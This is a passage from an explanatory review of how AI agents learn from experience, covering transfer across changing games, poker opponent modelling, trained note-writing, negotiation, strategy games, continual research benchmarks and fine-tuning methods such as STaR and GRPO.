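An agent that replays an identical game can improve by copying the moves that worked last time. To test whether agents had learned more than that, Li and colleagues ran some of the changing games in two versions. In one, the agent played the same instance for ten episodes. In the other, the visible details changed each episode but the underlying rules stayed the same. The table gives the average rise in score per episode, measured as the slope of a straight line fitted to each agent's scores.

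| Agent | Same instance | New instance each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Every agent still improved when the game's details changed, so all of them probably learned something that transferred. Claude Sonnet 5 learned fastest when the details stayed the same, but its learning speed fell by more than half when they changed. Claude Opus 5 kept about 86% of its speed. Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex learned slightly faster when the details changed, but that difference is more likely to be noise than a real advantage.

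The logs show differences in how agents used what they had learned, which may explain why some transferred more than others. In SynergyCorp, a game where the player must satisfy different bosses, Claude Opus 5 applied a rule from earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from the beginning. In Poisoner, the player chooses dishes for a king and learns his tastes from what he accepts or rejects. One GPT-5 Mini run ignored this feedback and kept choosing dishes by their position on the menu, while Kimi K3 used each response to decide which quality of the food to test next.

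Some agents stored an action that had worked, and others stored the reason it worked. Only the reason is useful when the menu changes. This transfer is narrow, though, because the hidden rules were the same in every episode. The experiment doesn't test whether agents learn to discover rules faster in a game with different rules, which would be a broader skill.

### Haunted Inn: knowing the rules and planning ahead

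A player can know all the relevant rules and still play badly. In Haunted Inn, the player must give each guest a room that is safe for them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated the taboos that applied but assigned rooms greedily, choosing whatever worked for the current guest without considering the next ones. A later guest then had no safe room.

A player can know the rules of a game without planning ahead. Suppose two rooms are free. The first guest can sleep safely in either room, but the second guest is safe only in room A. Putting the first guest in room A breaks no rule and looks like a success, but it leaves only room B for the second guest. A player who plans ahead considers which rooms each assignment will leave for later guests, and so puts the first guest in room B.

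In the next episode, Claude Opus 5 reserved rooms for guests with fewer safe options. This is one of the clearest examples of an agent improving its strategy through experience, because the agent already knew the taboos and changed how it planned around them. But it is only one run, and handling the most restricted cases first is a standard method for allocation problems. The model had very likely seen this method in training, so the earlier failure may have prompted it to use something it already knew.

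Agents can gain points in Learn2Play Bench by discovering a rule or by planning better with it, and the scores don't separate the two. A cleaner test would give agents all the rules at the start, so that later gains had to come from better play. EBR-bench is closer to this, which makes the improvement of Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 on it more informative. Agents still have to find the objectives in that game, however, so some of the improvement may come from remembering their locations. If agents also lost fewer cards to fatigue as they practised, that would be stronger evidence of better play.

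Another approach is to measure the quality of a player's choices directly. *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026) describes an experiment by Yingying Guo and colleagues in which 32 students played 709 games of three competitive types, about 22 games per student. Over time, the students mostly shifted from moves with the largest immediate benefit to moves that prepared for later turns. Measures of behaviour specific to each game improved for 29 of the 32 students. This method can detect a change in strategy even if a player's win rate stays the same.

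Guo and colleagues applied the same measures to four agents designed to improve themselves, and found that their improvements were brief and often interrupted. The agents reflected on their games, but according to Fukai, the researchers concluded that the main problem was turning those reflections into reusable changes in behaviour.

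## Can agents learn to beat a particular opponent?

An opponent is harder to learn than the fixed hidden rules of Learn2Play Bench. A poker opponent acts on cards that the agent can't see, and usually shows them only if neither side folds. The agent has to infer the opponent's strategy from this partial evidence, work out which of its own actions do well against that strategy, and notice if the strategy changes.

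### How one habit changes the right bet

Poker players measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds in the last round of betting, the opponent has passed, and the agent's hand beats 70% of the hands the opponent might hold. The agent can pass too, in which case the better hand takes the pot, or it can bet 10 big blinds.

If the opponent never folds, the bet wins an extra 10 big blinds 70% of the time and loses 10 the rest of the time:

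0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4

Now suppose the opponent folds its worst 60% of hands. The agent gains nothing from those folds, because it would have beaten those hands anyway. The opponent calls with its best 40%, and the agent beats only a quarter of those:

0.4 × (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10) = −2

The results reverse if the agent is bluffing with a hopeless hand. The table shows how many big blinds the bet adds compared with passing:

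| Agent's hand | Opponent never folds | Opponent folds its worst 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Beats 70% of hands | +4 | −2 |
| Beats no hands | −10 | +2 |

Against the opponent who never folds, the agent should also bet more with its good hand. A bet of 50 adds 20 big blinds instead of 4.

An agent can quickly discover an opponent's habit of calling large bets, but only if it makes large bets. It learns little about this habit from small ones. If a typical player calls a large bet half the time, that player would call five in a row only about 3% of the time, so five straight calls suggest that the opponent calls more often than most.

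### 120 hands against three programs

The poker task in Continual Learning Bench tests whether agents adjust to particular opponents. The agent faces three opponents and meets two of them again. The calling station, which never folds, returns for hands 51 to 60, and the loose, aggressive program returns for hands 96 to 120. An agent that remembers an opponent should adapt faster the second time.

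Asawa and colleagues estimate that an expert who knew each program's rules, but not its hidden cards, would win 9.49 big blinds per hand, or about 1,139 over the whole run. An agent that has to discover the rules can't quite reach that total. These are the total winnings for some of the twelve systems, in big blinds:

| Model | Memory | Without history | With history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
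| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 284.5 | 343.0 | +58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 316.7 | 339.9 | +23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 317.0 | 115.4 | −201.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 141.9 | 143.5 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 133.6 | 95.8 | −37.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full history | 196.8 | 94.8 | −102.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history was the best system overall, but its history added only about 0.2 big blinds per hand. It won most of its chips through general poker knowledge it already had. On average, the twelve systems won about 20 big blinds less with their history than without it.

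### Whether card luck could hide learning

Luck matters less here than in an ordinary poker game, because the agent gets the same cards with and without its history. But one different decision can still swing a hand by up to 100 big blinds, the size of a full stack. Claude Code's five runs varied with a standard deviation of about 66 big blinds. If the single run without history is just as variable, the standard error of the gain is

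66 × √(1/5 + 1) ≈ 72

Claude Code's gain of 58.5 is therefore consistent with no learning. GPT-5.4's results without history also varied, from 64.5 to 141.9 across five kinds of harness.

Luck could not easily have hidden a large improvement, though. Claude Code could have gained about 854 big blinds, and even a quarter of that would have been about three times the standard error. So the agents may have learned a little about their opponents, but they missed most of what they could have learned.

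The notepad probably did reduce Claude Sonnet 4.6's winnings. With it, the model won 115 big blinds, far below all three of its totals without history. Its notes about one opponent may have misled it against the next.

Measuring small gains would take many more hands. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), language models played 20,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against each opponent, in episodes of 100 hands. The models saw the episode's full history, and the harness revealed both players' cards after every hand to help them learn. Each sequence of cards was dealt twice, with the players in opposite seats, so that neither side benefited from better cards. Going from 120 hands to 20,000 cuts random error by a factor of about 13. Running the same design with and without history would precisely measure how much the models gain from it.

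Smaller experiments can't settle the question. *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven models at one table for sessions of 20 hands and let three of them start with their notes from the previous session. With the notes, GPT-5.4's winnings rose by 115 chips per session, while Claude's fell by 43 and Kimi's by 109, on starting stacks of 1,000. Each figure comes from only ten pairs of sessions, and none is distinguishable from zero, so they are weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that GPT-5.4 uses old notes well and Kimi relies on them too heavily.

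Notes can also change an agent's play without being accurate. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker agents with memory files changed their style during play about twice as much as agents without them. But when the agents with files labelled an opponent as, say, more aggressive than usual, they got the direction right only 55% of the time, not clearly better than guessing.

### MemoPilot: training the model that writes the notes

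In *From Player to Master*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model called MemoPilot to write notes for another model that plays the game. After each match, MemoPilot reads the match record and its previous notes, then writes an analysis of the match, a list of hypotheses about the opponent with the evidence for each, and a short set of instructions. The player receives only the instructions, and its weights never change.

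The training method is GRPO, which EvoTest's online training baseline also used. For each opponent, the harness runs 16 copies of the same series of matches with the same cards. It scores each set of notes by

chips won in the next match − average for the 16 copies

and adjusts MemoPilot's weights toward notes with high scores. Rewarding notes for all later matches instead worked much less well. Cai and colleagues think that the luck in those matches drowned out the signal and pushed the model toward generic advice.

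The main game was limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. The same small model, Qwen2.5 14B, was the player, the opponent and the starting point for MemoPilot. Prompts gave the opponents different styles, 45 for training and 9 new ones for testing. One style was to play passively in the first two betting rounds, then raise as much as the rules allow in the third with any pair or any unfinished straight or flush.

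A match consists of two hands with the same cards, with the players swapping sides for the second. This cancels out most of the luck, so the total mainly reflects how well each side played. In one published match, the agent won 19 chips with the better cards and lost 22 with the worse ones, for a total of −3.

The table shows the average result over five matches:

| What the player sees | Chips per match |
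|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier matches | −1.36 |
| Reflexion's reflections | −1.27 |
| Full records of earlier matches | −1.22 |
| A true description of the opponent's strategy | −0.48 |
| Notes from Qwen2.5 14B without the training | −0.23 |
| A counter-strategy written by experienced human players | 1.08 |
| Notes from MemoPilot | 2.03 |

The player lost chips even when it had a true description of its opponent, the prompt that told the opponent how to play. The player still had to work out a response. For example, if an opponent raises in the third round with any pair, its raise often means a weak hand, and the player should call more often. Qwen2.5 14B apparently often failed to work out such responses. The human counter-strategy gave them to the player directly, which was worth about 1.6 chips per match. MemoPilot also gives direct instructions, and it can revise them based on how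 well they worked.

The wording of the notes matters less than their content. When another model rewrote MemoPilot's notes in more natural English, the player still won 1.65 chips per match.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also separates knowing about an opponent from acting on that knowledge. It attributes models' difficulty with strategic play to broken links between what they observe, what they believe and what they do.

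### Whether MemoPilot learns about the opponent

The trained notes may help simply because they give good general advice, rather than advice specific to the opponent. In one published series, MemoPilot's instructions after the second match were to stop folding to raises and to raise more often, which could help a timid player against almost anyone. In the third match, the player won 32 chips, including 13 that it won with the worse cards because the opponent folded.

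One of Cai and colleagues' experiments helps to test this explanation. The agent played five matches against one opponent, then kept its notes and played five more against either the same opponent or a new one. The table shows its average score in the last five matches. In rock-paper-scissors, a match has six rounds and the score is rounds won minus rounds lost.

| First five matches | Rock-paper-scissors | Limit hold'em |
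|---|---|---|
| Against a different opponent | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Against the same opponent | 5.22 | 3.58 |

Cai and colleagues take the hold'em result as evidence that MemoPilot can revise its beliefs when the opponent changes. But knowing the particular opponent added only 0.32 chips per match. Most of the player's improvement seems to come from advice that works against all the test opponents, rather than from learning about any one of them.

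In rock-paper-scissors, experience with the same opponent doubled the score to 5.22 out of 6. General advice helps little in this game, since no move is better than another until the player can predict the opponent. Many of the opponents follow exact rules, such as repeating a move unless it just lost, so an agent that finds the rule can win nearly every round.

A stronger untrained model can also write useful notes. The much larger Qwen3 235B won 1.31 chips per match playing with MemoPilot's notes and 1.16 with notes from Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's notes barely helped the smaller player, which still lost 1.26 chips per match, possibly because that player lacked the skill to use them.

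### Repeated negotiation

An agent also needs to know its opponent when it bargains. Suppose a seller has an item that cost $40 and a buyer can pay up to $60. The seller should ask for $60 if the buyer accepts any price within budget, but asking for $60 earns nothing if the buyer walks away from anything above $50. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no single strategy is best against every opponent in the two bargaining games it studies.

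The first experiment tested whether models adapt when they can simply see their past negotiations. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained over a sale 20 times for each of 49 combinations of prompts, such as "cunning" and "fairness valuing". In most combinations, the tracked agent did about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five. The models may still have learned something, because if both sides improved equally, neither would get a better price.

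Their own method builds on fictitious play, a method from the 1950s. A player assumes that the opponent will keep acting as it has on average, and chooses the best response. To apply this to negotiation, the harness takes these steps whenever the agent has to reply:

1. A model reads the past negotiations, summarises the opponent's strategy and learns to imitate it.
2. The agent's model proposes several strategies and writes a reply for each.
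3. The harness plays out the rest of the negotiation with each reply, using the imitation as the opponent.
4. The agent sends the reply that led to the best result.

In simple games with a fixed list of moves, a randomized version of fictitious play provably limits how far the player's average result falls short of the best fixed strategy. After T episodes, this shortfall is at most proportional to 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound. The guarantee doesn't directly apply to free-form conversation, because the harness can test only a few of the possible replies and its imitation of the opponent may be wrong.

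Liu and colleagues report that the method improved results significantly over repeated negotiations. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so the improvement comes from using the history of earlier negotiations to plan. This fits the MemoPilot result, in which the player also needed help turning information about the opponent into a response.

### Longer strategy games

*STRATA* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning in Red Alert, a real-time strategy war game. Players build an economy and an army at the same time, and a mistake may not matter until minutes later. Separate agents handle strategy, production and combat. After each match, a fourth agent reviews the record and proposes lessons. It makes a lesson permanent only when several matches support it, which should filter out some lessons based on luck.

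The system played 80 matches against the game's standard computer opponent and ended with 16 lessons. Some lessons were too broad at first, such as always attacking after completing the technology. With the lessons fixed, the system won all 10 test matches, compared with 3 of 10 without them. A difference that large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time. But every match used the same map and starting conditions, so the system may have learned to win that scenario more than to play the game well in general.

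Tian and colleagues then had two copies of the system continue from the same 16 lessons. One played ten matches against an opponent that attacks early, and the other played ten against an opponent that defends and builds. Three of the lessons diverged. The copy facing the early attacker learned to secure a second refinery before investing in technology, while the copy facing the defensive opponent learned to build a third refinery and another factory. These are sensible responses, but the researchers compared only the lessons and how often the system used them. Having each copy play the other's opponent would show whether the lessons help against a particular style.

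In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) gave an agent a memory of past StarCraft II games. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent won 75% of 20 games at the fifth of ten difficulty levels, compared with 60% for an earlier agent that kept no memory between games. With GPT-4o mini, it won 30% of 40 games at the sixth level. It won three of eight against opponents that build up their strength first, but only one of eight against opponents that rush.

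However, the memories came from five victories by a rule-based program, so the experiment tests whether a model can use another player's experience, not whether it can learn from its own games. The comparison with the earlier agent is also loose, because Wu and Hu took that agent's results from an older paper and used different maps.

*Agents of Change* (2025) adds more players and negotiation by comparing four agents in the board game Catan, where players trade resources and dice add luck. Each agent is more able to improve itself than the one before. But the simplest agent reads a raw description of the game, while the next also gets a clearer description and some strategic advice. If the second agent played better than the first, the gain would come from better information, not from learning.

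*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Richelieu, a system that plays Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayals, against copies of itself and uses its memory of those games to revise how it plans and negotiates. According to the survey, agents may not improve steadily in games with several agents. A strategy that beats the newest opponent can lose to an older one, just as paper beats rock but loses to scissors.

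### Opponents that adapt in return

Most of these opponents follow fixed rules or prompts, which makes the experiments repeatable but also makes it safe for an agent to commit fully to one counter-strategy. A person who keeps losing after calling large bets may start folding. In the earlier example, the agent's bet with a good hand would then lose 2 big blinds instead of gaining 4, and the agent would keep losing until it changed its strategy.

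Poker players can protect themselves with an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat in the long run, but it wins less from an opponent's mistakes. *Game Arena* prompts models to use such a strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit a weakness. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program that does both. It exploits several types of weak opponent and remains competitive against equilibrium play, but it is a specialised poker program trained on histories of many hands, not a general language model.

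Cai and colleagues tested MemoPilot against less predictable opponents. Its average fell from 2.03 chips per match to 1.76 when the opponent changed every five matches, and to 1.21 when it changed every two. MemoPilot averaged 1.25 against an opponent that also kept notes. That opponent was probably weak at adapting, because DeepSeek V3.2 wrote its notes, and DeepSeek's notes had raised the original player's score by only about 0.6 chips. They acknowledge that their system can fail if an opponent deliberately reverses its behaviour after the agent has committed to a response.

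People may adapt less than this worry assumes. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes people and language models playing a repeated game against bots that adapt to them. The researchers searched for short computer programs that reproduced each player's choices. For both people and models, the best programs predicted the opponent's next move from its past moves but did not account for the opponent doing the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 tracked more complex patterns than people did and won more often.

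A fixed opponent may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a person in a short, simple game. It is a worse substitute in a long negotiation or a series of poker sessions, where a person has time to study the agent and set a trap.

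## Does skill from smaller tasks carry over to larger ones?

Improvement on one repeated task is weak evidence of general skill, because an agent with a record of what worked last time can repeat it. A series of different tasks, each harder than the last, is a better test because the agent can't copy its earlier answers. If its history still helps, it must have kept something more general.

### Near and far transfer

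Transfer means applying what an agent learned in one situation to another. In near transfer, the situations share most of their structure. For example, an agent might forecast hourly readings from an electrical transformer, then forecast readings taken every fifteen minutes from a similar transformer. It can keep most of its code and adjust the time scale. In far transfer, the situations share only a general approach. If the agent then had to predict which borrowers will repay a loan, it could reuse the practice of testing a model on data left out of training, but little of its code.

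The changing games in Learn2Play Bench tested near transfer, since their hidden rules stayed the same. An early result, from *CLIN* (2023), suggested that written memory can support both near and far transfer. The paper's agent performs school science tasks, such as growing a plant, in a text simulation. Memory from earlier trials raised its first-attempt score by 4 points in new environments and by 13 points on new tasks.

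### A ladder of professional tasks

*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, is the largest test of whether agents can progress through a series of related tasks. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each with five levels. An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next.

In one ladder, a team makes chips that use an old version of a processor design. The agent first works out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks them for a security review, and finally writes a notice for customers about chips already on sale. Each level depends on findings from earlier ones.

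A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist that the agent can't see. In the first trial, agents had one submission per level. In the second, an agent that failed learned which broad category of requirements it had missed and could submit once more. The agents' weights stayed fixed, but they could keep notes and other stored material throughout all 120 ladders. These are the results for six of the 17 systems:

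| System | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, two submissions | Ladders finished, two submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in Hermes-Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Hermes-Agent | 21.8% | 27.3% | 13.3% |
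| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw | 11.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |

The best system finished 28 of the 120 ladders. The harness mattered a lot. All six models that ran in both the Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw harnesses passed more levels in Hermes-Agent. The second submission raised the median system's score by 5.3 percentage points, but that gain reflects both the feedback and the extra try.

These numbers don't measure how much the agents learned, because they also depend on task difficulty and the researchers didn't run the same agents without their earlier experience. They acknowledge that measuring how much that experience contributed would require a matched run in which the harness resets before each ladder.

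Later levels are harder partly because their checklists are longer. The average checklist grows from 18.7 items at the first level to 36.8 at the fifth. With one submission, Claude Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels. If it had the same independent chance of meeting every item, that chance would be about 98.76%, and the longer checklist alone would lower its pass rate:

first level: 0.9876^18.7 ≈ 0.79

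fifth level: 0.9876^36.8 ≈ 0.63

Over all five levels, this agent would finish about 19% of ladders, and Claude Opus 5 finished 20%. The match is partly a coincidence, since real items vary in difficulty and often fail together. But an agent that learned nothing could plausibly have climbed about as far as Claude Opus 5 did.

With one submission, the median system passed 50% of second levels after passing the first, and 75% of fifth levels after passing the fourth. This increase would probably occur even without learning, because agents reached the fifth level only on ladders they had already found manageable.

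Resetting the harness before each ladder would measure what agents carry from one ladder to the next, but a different control is needed to measure what they carry from level to level within a ladder. Because the benchmark can start an agent at any level with the earlier files already prepared, researchers could start a fresh agent at the fourth level and compare it with one that had climbed there. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) includes a similar comparison, in which agents try an advanced task either directly or after completing two related basic ones.

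### Larger tasks made from smaller ones

Whether experience helps an agent depends partly on how much of the later task it has already done. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) controls this directly. In its compositional streams, the agent can reuse solutions, evidence or routines from earlier tasks in later ones. For example, it might write a function that reads dates and later need that function inside a larger program. The naive streams don't guarantee that earlier work will be useful.

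Several memory designs were tested on coding, online research and language tasks. The compositional streams showed clear differences between the designs in how well agents learned, but the naive streams mostly did not. On naive streams and on separate tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. The weak results on the held-back tasks suggest that agents mostly reused particular pieces of work, as they did on the Continual-ARC puzzles.

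*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more basic requirement, keeping track of a large task across separate sessions. In the shopping tasks, an agent might buy a camera body in one session and a lens that fits it in another. In the travel tasks, it plans a trip for one person, then five to eight others join one at a time with requests such as having dinner with Rebecca on the second day.

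The table shows the best result among the 13 systems on each kind of task. For shopping and travel, success means the complete set of purchases or plans meets every requirement. For the others, it means answering the final question correctly.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Highest success rate | Highest share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for items that fit together | 150 | 12% | 79% |
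| Planning a group trip | 270 | 0% | 6% |
| Web search with added conditions | 221 | 28% | 21% |
| Mathematical derivations | 40 | 25% | 33% |
| Physics derivations | 20 | 60% | 68% |

The systems' average success rates across the five kinds of task ranged from 9% to 20%. Agents could often handle parts of a shopping task but seldom completed all of it, and every system's success rate fell in later sessions. In travel planning, the best system met 62% of the individual constraints, but no system produced a complete plan that worked.

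Different kinds of memory helped with different problems. GPT-5 mini averaged 16% with its full history in context, 17% to 20% with systems that search past records, and 12% to 14% with systems that mostly condense or reorganise them. On the web search tasks, where one session could exceed 120,000 tokens, simple keyword search raised the model's success rate from 6% to 28%.

These results come from small or older models, so current models would probably do better. A later test in *Harness the Memory* (2026) also shows how much the model matters, since the small model Qwen3 8B met only 2.6% to 4.0% of the travel constraints with every kind of memory.

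*MemoryArena* doesn't compare agents with and without memory in its main results, so it can't measure gain either. It also mostly tests whether an agent remembers its earlier choices, not whether making them improved its judgement. Remembering them still matters for strategy, because a plan that runs over several sessions fails if the agent forgets what it has committed to.

### Research with and without a history

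*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng et al., 2026) includes the comparison that these benchmarks lack. Its agents have 30 minutes for each machine-learning research task, in which they write code, train and test models, and choose one to submit. The tasks come in nine series of three to five related problems.

In the stateful runs, the agent kept the same session and workspace throughout a series, including its conversation history, code, files and experimental results. In the stateless runs, it started each task with a new session and an empty workspace. The researchers excluded the first task of each series, where neither agent has a history, leaving 32 tasks per agent.

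They compared the quality of the first working solution, the quality of the final one, and how quickly the agent found good solutions. The speed measure is the average, over the whole time limit, of the best score so far:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (best score by time t) dt

Here B is the time limit, and the score is zero until the agent has a working solution. Suppose B is 30 minutes and two agents each find one solution worth 80 points out of 100. The first finds it after 15 minutes and averages 40, while the second finds it after 7.5 minutes and averages 60. The second agent scores 20 points higher on this measure although its solution is no better.

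The table shows how much the agents' scores changed with a history, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Agent | Minutes to first solution, without → with history | First solution | Speed measure | Final solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.7 → 9.5 | +1.8 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.3 → 7.7 | +7.0 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 → 7.7 | +1.3 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5 → 6.1 | −1.0 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
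| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 → 8.4 | +3.0 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Every agent started faster with a history, and four of the five started with a better solution. But only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions on average. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with a history led by an average of 24 points. By the end, the agents without a history had narrowed the gap to 1.2 points.

Even some of the speed gains are uncertain. Qin and colleagues repeated the full comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its speed gain varied by up to 7.1 points between repetitions, which is more than its average gain. The large speed gains for Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are much more certain. Sonnet's improvement in final solutions is less certain because it comes mostly from two of the nine series. Without them, the average improvement falls from 7.6 points to about 1.2.

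The agents learned from a history how to begin a task, but there is no sign that they learned to run better experiments after that. With a history, four of the five agents produced fewer working solutions per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 11.8 to 6.7. When the researchers started the clock at each agent's first working solution, the speed gain nearly vanished for every agent except Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they also subtracted the quality of that first solution, the gain was slightly negative for all five.

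A longer history didn't reliably help either. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 did the same forecasting task after two, four or six earlier tasks. Its first solution was 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points better, respectively, than with no history, but its final solution was never better. After six tasks, its speed measure was 31 points worse. Each result comes from a single run.

The nine series also allow a rough comparison of near and far transfer. Averaging the published results across the five agents gives these gains:

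| What the tasks in a series share | Speed measure | Final solution |
|---|---|---|
| The same artificial data, with a different question each time (three series) | +19.8 | +0.9 |
| The same type of transformer, at different stations and time scales | +4.7 | −0.2 |
| Only general methods, with an unrelated dataset each time | +10.1 | +2.0 |

The speed gain was largest when the data stayed the same, as might be expected if near transfer helps most. But the series of unrelated datasets was the only one of the nine in which all five agents finished with better solutions. This is some evidence of far transfer, though the gain was small, at two points, and came from single runs.

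### What helps a lesson transfer

As the changing games in Learn2Play Bench suggested, a lesson is more likely to transfer if it records why an action worked. Suppose an agent forecasting hourly electricity use finds that the reading from 24 steps earlier is a good predictor. If it stores only "look 24 steps back", the lesson fails on quarter-hourly data, where 24 steps is six hours. An agent that stored "use the same time yesterday, because demand follows a daily cycle" could work out that it needs to look 96 steps back.

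In one case that Qin and colleagues describe, an agent made this kind of adjustment. They had agents write cards about earlier experiments, each with a claim, the evidence for it, and the conditions in which it should hold or fail. An agent in Codex then used cards from related tasks to forecast solar power. The cards suggested a model built around a repeating pattern. The agent checked the new data, found that the strongest pattern repeated about every 288 steps, not 96, and changed the model to match. Its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with cards from unrelated tasks. By the end, the errors were closer, at 0.41 and 0.48.

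But across four tasks, relevant cards didn't consistently help. Claude Sonnet 4.6's final score was 14.7 points higher with relevant cards than with none, and 14.9 points higher with unrelated cards. For GPT-5.4, the gains were 5.0 and 4.8 points. Having any cards at all may have prompted more careful work, or the runs without cards may have been unlucky. Either way, the relevant cards' information about the task can't explain these gains.

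*ReasoningBank*, Google Research's paper on its own memory system, is similarly hard to interpret. It reports that an agent's lessons developed from simple checklists, such as looking for page links, into rules for cross-checking a task against the filters active on a page. The later rules sound more general. But when Ye and colleagues shuffled the order of the browsing tasks, agents using the same memory system did worse than agents with no memory, so sophisticated lessons don't guarantee transfer.

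### When an old lesson does harm

Agents can also have the opposite problem, repeating an action after the conditions for it have changed. In one series, Claude Opus 5 began its first task by training a large set of models and ran out of time before it had anything to submit. It correctly identified the mistake and wrote itself a rule to produce a valid submission within about three minutes, before any fine-tuning.

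The rule prevented another missing submission, but Claude Opus 5 then became too cautious. On a later task, it trained a small model on part of the data, made only two valid submissions and scored 0.978 out of 1. Without a history, Claude Opus 5 made eight, tried a much wider range of approaches and scored 0.998. Competition for computing power also slowed the series with a history, so memory may not explain the whole difference. A better rule would have been to submit something early and then explore in the remaining time.

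When a new task closely resembles an old one, an agent can find it harder to question what it learned before. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received 21 cards, some of which seemed to describe the exact dataset it was working on. It reused the type of model they recommended and had a working solution in 9 minutes, but its final error was 0.588. With unrelated cards, it took 21 minutes but tried more approaches, and its final error was 0.543. With no cards, the error was 0.538.

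Limiting which tasks can use each stored skill can reduce this harm. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on 12 rounds of code repairs, in which several families of similar tasks kept returning. With the same stored skills and completed tasks, a skill that helped its own family could improve or harm overall performance, depending only on which other tasks could retrieve it. The proposed system therefore retrieves a skill only for the family it came from. This protects other tasks from bad advice but also prevents far transfer, because the agent can't use a skill on a new kind of task even when it would help.

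## What changes when the model is trained on its own attempts?

Most of the agents described so far kept their lessons in notes, files or code. A developer can instead train the model on records of past attempts, which stores the lessons in its weights and may teach it skills that are hard to describe in words.

Training also changes which agents improve. To train a model at poker, a developer would have many copies of it play thousands of hands, pool the trajectories and use them to update the weights. No copy gets better during a hand, and none can later recall a particular hand. Every agent that runs on the updated model plays better, including agents playing their first hand. But a deployed agent normally doesn't improve this way from the hands it plays.

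### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

The simplest method is to keep the attempts that worked and train the model to imitate them. STaR (2022) did this with reasoning problems, and successors such as ReST-EM follow much the same steps:

1. The model attempts each problem, usually several times.
2. A program checks the final answers and discards the failed attempts.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rest, which means adjusting its weights to make it more likely to produce the same text.
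4. The updated model attempts the problems again, and the cycle repeats.

As Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) explain in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, this amounts to a simple form of reinforcement learning. The weights move in the direction

average of r × ∇ log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to an attempt, ∇ log p is the change to the weights that raises this probability fastest, and r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Failed attempts drop out of the average, so the model learns what to repeat but not what to avoid. It also imitates everything in a successful attempt, including the mistakes. If a poker agent makes a bad call and a lucky card saves it, that hand counts as a success.

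### Group-relative advantages

GRPO, the method behind MemoPilot's trained notes, learns from failures too. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the harness scores each one. Every attempt then gets an advantage, which compares it with the rest of its group:

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

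If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58.

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantage of a success is √((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of the group that succeeded, so rarer successes change the model more. In a group of eight attempts, a single success gets an advantage of 2.65, while each of seven successes gets 0.38.

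If all the attempts in a group fail, however, their rewards all equal the mean and the model learns nothing from them. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare winning plan. If a model tries such a plan once in 100 attempts, a group of eight includes it about 8% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47%. *BroRL* (2025) proposes larger groups to improve training, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) uses them in a later phase of training to make high-reward strategies easier to discover.

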